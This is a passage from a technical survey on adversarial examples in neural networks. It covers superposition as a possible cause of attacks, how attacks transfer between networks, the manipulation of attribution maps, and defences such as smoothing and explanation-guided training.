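| Evidence after | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Score after | 0.54 | 0.56 | −0.54 | −0.56 |

The network's answer changes from class 1 to class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence, 0.57 against 0.53. Each of the four changes takes 0.03 off the 0.10 gap between the two leading scores, but only two of them affect the evidence for classes 1 and 2.

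An attack of this form succeeds as soon as the change to each number exceeds 0.025, but the correct answer remains class 1 until the change reaches 0.05. Everything in between is an adversarial example. A network with four dimensions could give each class its own, and its answer would then change only when the correct answer did. (If evidence can't fall below zero, the attacker can leave class 4 alone and change the other three numbers by 0.034, which still works.)

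### The optimal attack

The pattern (−1, 1, 1, −1) is the most efficient one for an attacker with a Euclidean budget, as Stevinson and colleagues' formula confirms. Let a linear network compute $h = W_e x$ and the scores $z_c = w_c \cdot h$. To raise the score of class $k$ relative to class $j$ as much as possible with a perturbation of length at most ε, the attacker should choose

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

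A perturbation δ moves the activations by $W_e \delta$, so it changes the gap $z_k - z_j$ by $(w_k - w_j) \cdot W_e \delta$. This equals $g \cdot \delta$, where $g = W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g \cdot \delta$ is at most the length of $g$ times the length of δ, with equality only when δ points along $g$.

Each entry of $g$ is the dot product of one input's direction with $w_k - w_j$. In the example, $w_2 - w_1$ is (−1, 1), and its dot products with the four class directions are −1, 1, 1 and −1. The formula covers only one pair of classes, so an attacker with a particular target class may also have to keep a third class from getting the highest score.

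Stevinson and colleagues checked the formula on their artificial task, in which the correct class is the group of numbers with the largest sum. They measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbations PGD found and the ones the formula predicted, which is 1 for identical directions and averages 0 for random ones. The cosine was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Adding a ReLU and a bias to the output hardly changed the figures for the two larger networks. In the largest setting, the cosine was still 0.55 for an attack that uses no gradients.

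The match with PGD is less surprising than it looks, since PGD follows the gradient and $g$ is exactly the gradient of the gap between two scores. The formula also holds without superposition, giving (−1, 1, 0, 0) when each class has a separate dimension. For this reason, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability. Superposition adds the non-zero entries for the two unrelated classes, so experiments that change the overlap are more informative.

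In one experiment, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged. In another, they gave the network as many dimensions as classes. The network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any budget they tried, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

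They also varied the number of classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with two dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Network with five dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

More classes make the task harder even without overlap, since the two largest sums tend to be closer together. That may be why accuracy is lower with five classes than with two at one class per dimension, where nothing overlaps. But accuracy falls by much more than that difference along each row. Accuracy is also higher with more dimensions at a fixed number of classes per dimension, so crowding isn't the only factor.

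### Why the same attack works on another network

Suppose a second network solves the four-class problem but swaps the directions of classes 3 and 4. Its first two scores are $x_1 - x_4$ and $x_2 - x_3$. On the altered evidence (0.57, 0.53, 0.03, −0.03), these are 0.60 and 0.50, the same as before the attack, because the changes to classes 3 and 4 now cancel the changes to classes 1 and 2. The two networks are equally vulnerable, but fooling each one requires a different attack.

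If the second network's directions were instead a rotated copy of the first's, the dot products would be the same, and so would the best attack. Transfer should therefore depend on whether separately trained networks learn the same arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues expected this to depend on the data, because a network performs better when features that often occur together interfere little with one another.

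They trained networks from different random starts on three versions of the task and tested 45 pairs of networks for each. When the inputs were independent, the arrangements varied and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs came in pairs that were active together, 33% transferred. In the third version, the classes formed a circle and neighbouring classes were often active at the same time. This forced nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

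Matching arrangements are sufficient for transfer but not necessary. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compare two networks. The first is $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, with activations $\phi(x)$ and reading vector $w$. The second has activations $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and reading vector $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and every attack on the input does the same harm to both. Yet $Q$ can stretch the activation space so that two features overlap heavily in one network and hardly at all in the other. The combined effect of writing and reading, $W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$, is what has to match. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, the arrangement determines this effect because those networks write and read each class along nearly the same direction.

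Direct edits to activations transfer less well between networks than changes to the input. If $Q$ is a random rotation of a layer with $H$ dimensions, the best edit for the first network is as likely to harm the second as to help it, and the average size of its effect is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ as large, or 3.5% for 512 dimensions. Gupta and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on ten ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random initialization. Input perturbations worked nearly as well on networks that hadn't been used to create them, while edits to internal layers mostly failed on those networks. The perturbation budgets were larger than the usual 8/255, so the experiment is weak evidence about very small changes. The results don't conflict with the success of feature-matching attacks on commercial models, since those attacks choose a target in activation space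 but change only the input image.

### Image classifiers

Nobody has a full list of the features a network uses for photographs, so Stevinson and colleagues studied the class directions in the last layer, which anyone with the weights can read off. They trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow linear layer just before the class scores. When this layer has only two dimensions, the directions for ten classes must overlap heavily.

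For a perturbation that changes the answer from class $s$ to class $t$, they calculated two numbers for each of the remaining classes:

$$r_c = w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s), \qquad a_c = \nabla_x z_c \cdot \delta$$

The prediction $r_c$ uses only the last layer's weights. The measurement $a_c$ estimates how much the perturbation pushes the picture towards class $c$. In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the perturbation also pushed the picture towards "ship" and away from "horse", as predicted from the overlaps. The table gives the average correlation between $r$ and $a$ on CIFAR-10, and accuracy in percent. The correlations and the accuracy under attack are for a budget of 2/255.

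| Dimensions before the class scores | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap of class directions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation of prediction and measurement | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy, normal pictures | 57.6 | 78.2 | 87.5 | 89.1 |
| Accuracy, blurred or noisy pictures | 50.2 | 66.5 | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| Accuracy under attack | 11.5 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 13.8 |

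On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Two other network designs showed the same trend. The researchers also saw this trend without a narrow layer when they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As they did so, the number of dimensions carrying 95% of the variation in the activations dropped from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

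Part of this trend follows from the geometry alone. When all ten scores depend on a point in a plane, pushing that point from "truck" towards "car" largely determines what happens to the other eight scores. With ten dimensions, the class directions can be nearly at right angles, so the predicted side effects are close to zero and there is little to correlate. The correlations show that attacks have the side effects the geometry requires, but not that these side effects make the attacks succeed.

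The last row of the table suggests that they often aren't. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that narrow networks aren't simply weaker, since accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures rises with accuracy on normal ones while accuracy under attack stays flat. But the overlap fell by four fifths from left to right, and the networks became no harder to attack. They became slightly easier to attack relative to their accuracy on normal pictures, since the attack left 20% of the original accuracy with two dimensions and 15% with ten. A smaller attack budget than 2/255 might reveal a benefit from reducing overlap, but on these results, overlap in the last layer can't be the main reason these classifiers are vulnerable.

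They claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but leave open whether it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and some possible weaknesses don't involve superposition. One example is the very high dimension of the region of inputs that a network assigns to each class.

### Does robustness reduce superposition?

Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, where they suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Using the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, they varied the amount of superposition and measured robustness, then varied robustness and measured superposition.

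Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition by training 30 networks on data in which features were present between 10% and 100% of the time. Networks trained on rarer features had more superposition and were more vulnerable. For attacks built like those of Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs under attack, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should, by itself, make networks trained on rarer features less vulnerable, because fewer active features leave an attacker fewer routes through the ReLUs.

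Vulnerability to a standard gradient attack dipped at one point in the series, where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, like the four classes in the worked example. In this arrangement, each feature interferes with only one other, and the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it whenever the feature being interfered with is absent. Risk therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as on the number of features per dimension.

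For the reverse intervention, they trained the networks on an equal mixture of normal and attacked inputs. These networks had fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones trained on equally sparse data. In one pair they compared closely, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one. Elhage and colleagues had already found that such training reduces superposition, but they had to allow perturbations of 80% of the input's length to eliminate it.

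Nobody can yet adjust superposition throughout a real network or measure it directly, so Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy. They trained the autoencoders on activations from versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different degrees of robustness, and allowed each autoencoder to use only 8, 16 or 32 features at a time. The more robust the network, the smaller the error. They attribute this to less superposition, reasoning that more superposition means more features to capture and more ways to confuse them, and say they know of no other change that could lower the error. Another possible explanation is that robust networks ignore fine detail, so their activations vary in fewer ways and are easier to compress whether or not features overlap. Gorton and Lewis rescaled the activations before training the autoencoders,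 which rules out differences in overall size but not this explanation.

They also counted active features. PGD raised the average number in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, while the one-step attack raised it only to 128. The increase under PGD would fit an attack that works through many small interferences, but it could also occur because an autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures needs more features to describe any activation unlike those in its training data.

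Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained a different result with another proxy. They calculated each autoencoder feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and counted the effective number of features as

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Four equally active features count as 4. If one accounts for 97% of the activity and the other three for 1% each, the four count as about 1.2.

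If superposition caused vulnerability, adversarial training should always lower the number of effective features. It raised the number by up to 100% on easy tasks with two classes and lowered it by up to 60% on tasks with ten classes. Narrow networks tended to lose features, and wide networks tended to gain them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in deep layers rose up to fourfold.

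The two results may be compatible. By Bereska and colleagues' account, a network of the same size should have less room for extra features on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and is a harder task than CIFAR-10. An effective feature count also doesn't measure how much the features overlap, so a network could hold more features in an arrangement that is less vulnerable to attack. Bereska and colleagues recommend using their counts only for comparisons, because the counts depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Their result still refutes the rule that a network must give up features to become robust.

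### Which features go

The toy experiments did not explain why adversarial training reduces superposition. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that the network drops its fragile features and then has fewer to store. He used the same kind of network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and counted a feature as dropped if the length of its direction had shrunk below 0.01. When the features were identically distributed, adversarially trained networks dropped more of them than ordinary networks did at all four sparsity levels he studied.

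He then decided in advance which features would be fragile by multiplying 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2. At every level of sparsity, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 small features. The ordinarily trained network dropped none at the two highest levels of sparsity.

The experiment's design almost guarantees this perfect agreement. The perturbation budget was 10% of the average length of the input, and the large features account for nearly all of that length. Given how Elimadi generated the data, the budget is roughly 0.9 to 1.4, while a small feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker therefore has several times the budget needed to erase or fake a small feature. Dropping a small feature also adds very little to the network's loss, because the loss is the squared error and a feature 30 times smaller contributes 900 times less to it.

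In Ilyas and colleagues' account, by contrast, a classifier loses accuracy when it gives up its non-robust features. Elimadi's network only has to rebuild its input, so its small features have no label to predict, and he describes them as an approximation. The experiment shows that adversarial training removes features too weak to survive the attack. It does not show whether adversarial training removes useful but fragile patterns from an image classifier in the same way.

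Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more harmful overlaps than the ones the network kept. But he calculated these overlaps after rescaling the directions, and a direction shorter than 0.01 has almost no influence on the network, whatever it overlaps with.

If his explanation is right, it weakens part of the case for superposition as the cause. A network that drops fragile features becomes more robust and has less superposition, even if the overlap was harmless. Gorton and Lewis's reverse intervention would then give the same result whether or not superposition was a cause. Elimadi's first experiment limits this objection, because adversarial training removed some features even though all of them had the same strength. Interference is a more plausible reason for that removal.

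### Fragile patterns or crowded directions?

The non-robust features and superposition accounts both attribute vulnerability to something that improves accuracy. In the first, the network uses extra clues in the data, and in the second, it represents extra features. Both also explain why attacks transfer between networks by pointing to the data, from which separate networks learn either the same fragile patterns or the same arrangement of feature directions. Evidence that attacks transfer therefore doesn't favor one account over the other.

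Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of the pattern in the data that any classifier relying on the pattern inherits. Stevinson and colleagues argue instead that the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile in a network that doesn't. The four-class example clearly illustrates their argument. All the evidence is valid, the correct answer depends on nothing else, and a network with two more dimensions would be immune.

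Superposition could also account for some findings that seemed to favour fragile patterns. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment worked because perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves. Superposition could also explain the recognisable shapes that Menn and colleagues found in averaged perturbations, if the side effects differ between networks and cancel out while the push on the relevant features remains. Where the data do not determine how features are arranged, superposition produces attacks that fool a single network, like the "bugs" that Nakkiran and Crawford and colleagues described. Nobody has tested whether those bugs come from interference.

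Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it remains unresolved how common this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks and whether their vulnerability requires it. Experiments could most clearly separate the overlap and fragile-pattern explanations by varying width. If overlap is the problem, a wider network with the same features should be harder to attack, but if the problem is patterns that are fragile in the data, extra width should not help. Widening the last layer of the vision transformers brought almost no benefit, which supports the fragile-pattern explanation, but interference could have continued in the eleven or twelve earlier layers.

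## Explanations that change while the answer stays the same

Fragile patterns and overlapping directions help explain how a small change to an input can produce a wrong answer. In obfuscation, a small change alters the explanation for the answer but not the answer itself.

### Scoring the parts of an input

Most of the research concerns attribution maps, which score how much each part of an input mattered to a prediction. For a picture, the scores form a heat map. For a loan application, they form a list with one number per entry. The simplest map is the gradient of the winning class's score $f$:

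$$\phi(x) = \nabla_x f(x)$$

A pixel gets a large score if a tiny change to it would change $f$ a lot. Integrated gradients, a popular refinement, averages the slopes along a straight line from a reference picture $\bar{x}$ (often plain black) to $x$, and multiplies each average by the difference between the two pictures:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x})\big)\, dt$$

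These scores add up to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$. Other methods start from the output and pass credit backwards through the network, layer by layer.

Attribution methods often disagree even without an attack. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method relies on assumptions, such as what to put in place of a missing feature, and that an attribution map means little to a reader who doesn't know those assumptions.

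### The findings of 2017 and 2019

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) asked how far an attribution map can change while the predicted class stays the same. They tested three attribution methods on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small classifier, had classified correctly. To compare two maps, they calculated the rank correlation of the pixel scores and counted how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels (about 2% of a picture) the maps shared.

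Even random noise had a large effect. Moving each pixel up or down by 8 levels at random left, on average, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in the top 1,000 for all three methods. Perturbations of the same size chosen to alter the map did far more damage, and integrated gradients resisted them best. For random noise, the pixel counts exaggerate what a person would notice, because the noise reshuffled the top pixels but left the overall shape of the map largely intact. A chosen perturbation could move the whole bright area. In one image of a trailer truck, the bright area shifted to a cloud above the truck.

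The same weakness affected a method that explains a prediction by listing the training pictures that most influenced it. After a deliberate perturbation, on average only two of the five most influential pictures remained in the top five.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can also choose what the new map looks like. For each of six attribution methods, they took 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and tried to alter one photograph so that its map matched the other's. For example, a picture of a dog ended up with the map of a cat. The classifier, VGG-16, still gave every altered picture its original class, and the median change in its class probabilities was about 0.001.

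The new maps closely resembled their targets and the altered pictures closely resembled the originals, whether measured by structural similarity, Pearson correlation or mean squared error. Three other network designs gave similar results. Researchers still use this test to compare attribution methods, and *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) repeats it on VGG-16 with 100 pairs.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the maps are still correct. A gradient map accurately measures a network's sensitivity at one exact input, both before and after the perturbation. They attribute the problem to the network, whose sensitivity changes abruptly between nearby inputs.

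### A flat output with a turning gradient

A function of two inputs is enough to reproduce the effect:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01 \sin(100\,x_2), \qquad \nabla f = \big(1,\; \cos(100\,x_2)\big)$$

At $x_2 = 0$ the gradient is (1, 1), so the two inputs look equally important. At $x_2 = 0.0157$ it is (1, 0), and the second input looks irrelevant, though $f$ has moved by only 0.01. At $x_2 = 0.0314$ the gradient is (1, −1) and $f$ is back at its starting value. The ripple is too low to change the output much, but narrow enough that its sides are steep.

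The second derivative measures how fast the slope changes, and here it reaches 100. For a network, Ghorbani and colleagues approximate the change in the gradient by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the table of second derivatives and $\delta$ is the perturbation. In a linear model, $H$ is zero and the map never changes. In a nonlinear model with many inputs, a perturbation can make thousands of small terms add up, as in the weighted sum with 3,072 terms, but here the total is a change in slope.

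Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a bound. Consider all the inputs that give the same output as $x$. They form a surface, much as points at the same height form a contour line on a map, and the gradient is always at right angles to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient rescaled to length 1. For two points $p$ and $p_0$ that lie close together on the surface,

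$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d(p, p_0)$$

In words, the map can change by at most the sharpest curvature nearby, $\lambda_{\max}$, times the distance between the two inputs measured along the surface. The second inequality applies to networks that use the softplus activation function, a ReLU with a rounded corner:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

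$C$ depends on the weights, and a larger β makes the corner sharper. As β grows, softplus approaches the ReLU and the right-hand side grows without limit. The surfaces of a ReLU network consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the gradient can jump.

In the example, moving from (0, 0) to (−0.01, 0.0157) keeps $f$ at zero. The sharpest curvature is 100 and the distance along the contour is 0.0191, so the bound allows a change of up to 1.91. The actual change is 0.77, a turn of 45 degrees. Two vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so the bound excludes almost nothing. A small bound guarantees a stable map, but when the bound is large the map may or may not be stable. The theorem also covers only gradient maps, although the attacks in the experiments succeeded against other kinds of methods too.

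### Maps for vision-language models

CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, allows a different kind of map. It divides a picture into patches and computes a vector for each, and the map shows how similar each vector is to the vector for a phrase such as "bench". *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, May 2026) tested whether small perturbations could move these maps towards an irrelevant part of the picture without changing CLIP's answer. The tests used three versions of CLIP and pictures from ImageNet, MS-COCO and Flickr30k.

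The table gives the overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after the perturbation. The overlap is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either, so 1 means the two sets are identical.

| CLIP version | ImageNet | MS-COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

If the two sets are the same size, the lowest figure, 0.45, means that 62% of the top patches stayed in place, and the highest means that 93% did. Babadi and Karimipour conclude that explanations "can be arbitrarily manipulated", which is far too strong for these numbers. Some of their pictures do show the bright area moving from an object to the background, but on average most of the top patches stayed in place, and on Flickr30k nearly all did.

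The largest change in any class probability was 0.004 for two of the ImageNet combinations and rounded to zero for the other seven. Even a shift as small as 0.004 can matter, because the probabilities in this study are spread thinly over the possible answers. When the researchers ran ordinary attacks on two pictures for comparison, the answer changed alongside shifts of between 0.0014 and 0.0061. The evidence that the answers stayed the same is therefore strongest for the seven combinations whose largest change rounded to zero.

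One of the study's checks also casts doubt on its explanation of the cause. The researchers removed the part of their objective that targets the map, which should have left the map nearly unchanged. Instead, the map moved slightly more, with the overlap falling from 0.79 to 0.72. Perturbations made for one version of CLIP had a weaker effect on the others, with overlaps from 0.59 to 0.86.

The curvature account does not directly apply here because these maps are not gradients. CLIP's answer depends on a single summary vector for the whole picture, while the map depends on the separate vectors for the patches, so one can change without the other.

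### Smoothing the explanation

To make gradient maps more stable, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed rounding off the network's sharp bends by replacing every ReLU with a softplus, with β around 1, only when computing the explanation. The original network still gives the answers. As they lowered β, the maps of manipulated pictures returned to roughly what they had been before the attack. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map instead, but in their tests the resulting maps matched the attacker's target much less closely, even with similar or larger changes to the picture.

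Another way to smooth a map is to average it over noisy copies of the input, a method called SmoothGrad:

$$\phi_{SG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)}\left[\nabla f(x + \eta)\right]$$

In the example with the ripple, the average has an exact form:

$$\phi_{SG}(x) = \left(1,\; e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2} \cos(100\,x_2)\right)$$

With a standard deviation σ of 0.05, the factor in front of the cosine is about 0.000004, so the ripple disappears and the map is (1, 0) everywhere. With σ = 0.01, the factor is 0.61 and most of the ripple remains. The noise has to be wide compared with the ripple, but the ripple's width isn't known in advance for a real network. The formula also assumes an unlimited number of noisy copies. SmoothGrad typically uses 10 to 50, and even with 50 the second score would be off by about 0.1.

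Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for a network with a single layer, averaging the maps for noisy copies of an input, with a suitable noise distribution, gives exactly the same map as replacing the ReLU with a softplus. In deeper networks the two methods give similar but not identical maps, and softplus takes much less computation because it needs one pass through the network instead of one for every noisy copy.

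### Does smoothing explain a different function?

The average of the gradients is also the gradient of the average. SmoothGrad's map is thus a correct explanation of the smoothed function $\tilde f(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x + \eta)]$, which in the example is simply $x_1$, and the model that gives the answers is still $f$. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call the difference the explanation gap:

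$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int \left\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\right\|^2 dx$$

For the function with the ripple, the squared difference between the original and smoothed gradients averages 0.5, and the squared length of the original gradient averages 1.5. By this measure, smoothing removes a third of the gradient, although the ripple never changes the output by more than 0.01.

The smoothed function of a real network is rarely available, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimated the gap from how grainy the maps are. For a small ReLU network trained on ten ImageNet classes, the plain gradient map had a graininess of 0.390 in their units and SmoothGrad's had 0.286, a gap of 0.104. They then trained a network with a smooth activation function from the start. Its plain gradient map had a graininess of 0.202, and there was no gap because the map comes from the same network that gives the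 answers. This seems a better solution when the developer can retrain, though they measured graininess, not resistance to attack. The estimate is also rough, since two equally grainy maps that highlight different objects would have a gap of zero.

A defender of smoothing can reply that the plain gradient is sometimes less faithful than the smoothed one. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) gives a function of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, whose gradient keeps switching between (1, 0) and (0, 1). At $a = 20$, $b = 11.9$ the gradient is (1, 0), so $b$ appears to have no effect, but raising $b$ to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. The smoothed gradient is close to (0.5, 0.5), which describes that change much better.

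Which map is right depends on the size of the change being considered. In the example with the ripple, (1, 1) correctly predicts what happens if $x_2$ rises by 0.001, and (1, 0) is the better guide if it rises by 0.5. Someone who wants to know which parts of a scan matter presumably cares about the larger changes, so the smoothed map is more useful to them. But smoothing doesn't always make an explanation more stable. For one cubic function in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024), more smoothing made the explanation less faithful and no more robust.

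### Training for steadier maps

Developers can also train the network itself to have steadier gradients. Adversarial training, which is mainly meant to protect the answers, tends to produce sparser maps as well. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this to an implicit penalty on the size of the gradients. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that the maps of adversarially trained networks changed less when the researchers added noise to the picture, but had the drawback of changing more relative to how far the output moved.

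To remedy this, they blurred the activations after an early layer during adversarial training. On the measure that takes the output into account, where lower is better, the blur undid most of the deterioration from adversarial training on small pictures of clothing (11.03 for ordinary training, 13.12 for adversarial training and 11.77 with the blur). It undid almost none of it on CIFAR-10 (2.33, 2.55 and 2.54).

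They also showed maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision and asked whether they trusted the classification. On a five-point scale, average trust was 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 with the blur. The ordinary networks were about ten percentage points more accurate on both sets of pictures. The students therefore placed more trust in networks that had cleaner maps but were wrong more often, which is a reason to be careful about using user ratings to evaluate explanations.

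Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, made the explanation part of the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{cls} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{egl} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{reg}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{cls}$ is the usual classification loss. $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ penalises differences between a picture and its attacked version, both in the class probabilities and in the attribution map. $\mathcal{L}_{egl}$ brings the map closer to a guide that marks the regions the network should use, and $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ encourages sensible behaviour on blends of two pictures from the same class.

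People normally make a guide by outlining the objects in a picture by hand. Chen and colleagues avoided this work by using a greyscale copy of the picture, reasoning that contrast tends to reveal objects. But taken literally, this guide rewards the network for treating bright areas as important, including a pale sky.

The method protected the network's answers well. Under attack with a budget of 0.02, accuracy on one set of photographs was 55.7%, while none of the seven other methods exceeded 7.3%. The main comparison did not include plain PGD training, which might account for part of the gain. The results for explanations were mixed. If the highlighted areas matter, hiding them should lower the network's confidence, and it did so more than with any other method on five of eight datasets. Showing only the highlighted areas preserved confidence best on just one of the eight. Neither test measures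 how much a map changes under attack, so the paper's main results don't establish that the explanations became harder to manipulate.

### Keeping queries close to real data

Some explainers do not need gradients. LIME and SHAP, the most widely used, query the model on altered copies of an input and infer from the outputs which parts of the input mattered. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Rule of Thumb* that, by default, SHAP makes 500 extra queries per explanation and LIME makes 5,000. They note that such methods assume a model responds to synthetic inputs as it does to real ones.

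That assumption is often doubtful. Suppose an applicant is 60 and has 35 years of work experience. An explainer that changes the age to 20 and keeps the rest is testing the model on a person who can't exist. The training data included no such cases, so the explanation may describe behaviour that the model never shows on real applicants.

One defence is to restrict the queries to realistic data. Let $S$ be the set of features that stay fixed. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways to define the model's output when only those features are known:

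$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

The marginal version fills in the missing features from the population regardless of the fixed ones, which produces the impossible applicant. The conditional version uses only values that occur with the fixed ones. It stays close to the data but requires estimating how every combination of features depends on every other, which is hard when there are many features.

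The conditional version can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Take a model $f = x_1$ and a population in which $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ and both average zero. For the input (1, 1), SHAP credits each feature with its average contribution over the two possible orders of revealing them. With marginal queries, the scores are 1 and 0. With conditional queries, revealing either feature also reveals the other, so each gets 0.5. Similarly, a bank's model that used only income would appear to rely equally on postcode data that tracked income perfectly. This would be a false description of the model's computation, though it might be useful to an auditor looking for indirect discrimination.

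Rawal and colleagues explain a model using a record of real inputs and the model's answers, without synthetic queries. Their method hides features at random and fits a simple additive formula that predicts the answers from the features still visible. On court judgments, its scores matched the passages marked by human annotators slightly more closely than SHAP's did (0.77 against 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random scores got 0.47). Such an explanation identifies the features that best predict the model's behaviour, which may not be the ones the model uses.

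These defences deal with altered or unrealistic inputs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that people can also alter the model itself so that its explanations mislead.

### When an explanation ought to change

Every test so far treats a changed attribution map as a failure if the predicted class stays the same. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Robustness* (December 2025) that this is unfair to attribution methods. A perturbation might lower a network's confidence from 99% to 51% without changing the class, and a good explanation should reflect that large change in the network's response.

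They therefore count two inputs as similar only if the inputs are close and the network also gives the predicted class $y$ nearly the same logit:

$$\|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho \quad \text{and} \quad |F_y(\tilde x) - F_y(x)| \le \delta$$

An attribution method is robust if its maps for pairs of similar inputs differ little on average. To find similar inputs, Kiourti and colleagues trained a small image generator for each picture. They then ranked the attribution methods on a well-trained and a badly trained network for each of three datasets. Their measure gave the same ranking on both networks, while an older one did not. On CIFAR-10, the older measure placed integrated gradients last on the network with 83.9% accuracy and fourth on the one with 56.9%. The researchers take their consistent ranking as a sign that they are measuring the attribution method and not the quality of the network.

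The principle is sound, but the experiment applies it loosely. In the pictures shown, the logit can differ by up to 5, which is hardly the same response. If the other logits stay fixed, a drop of 5 cuts the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 150. A constant ranking is also a weak sign of quality, since a method that returned the same map for every picture would always rank as the most robust. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method tested but had the lowest fidelity, meaning its scores were the worst at predicting what happened when the researchers removed parts of the input.

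The 2019 results are still a problem under the stricter definition, because the output barely changed. In the ripple example, the inputs at $x_2 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0.0314$ are close together and have identical outputs, so they count as similar under any limits that allow that distance. Their gradients, (1, 1) and (1, −1), differ, but both are correct. Judging whether such a change is misleading still requires evidence about the computation itself, and the tools for examining it, such as sparse autoencoders, can also be unreliable.

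## How far readings of internal concepts can be trusted

A concept reading, unlike an attribution map, lists concepts that a network represents internally, such as "company results" or "curved beak". Most of these readings come from sparse autoencoders, which researchers add to a trained network, or from concept bottleneck models, which base their outputs on a set of named concepts.

### From activations to named concepts

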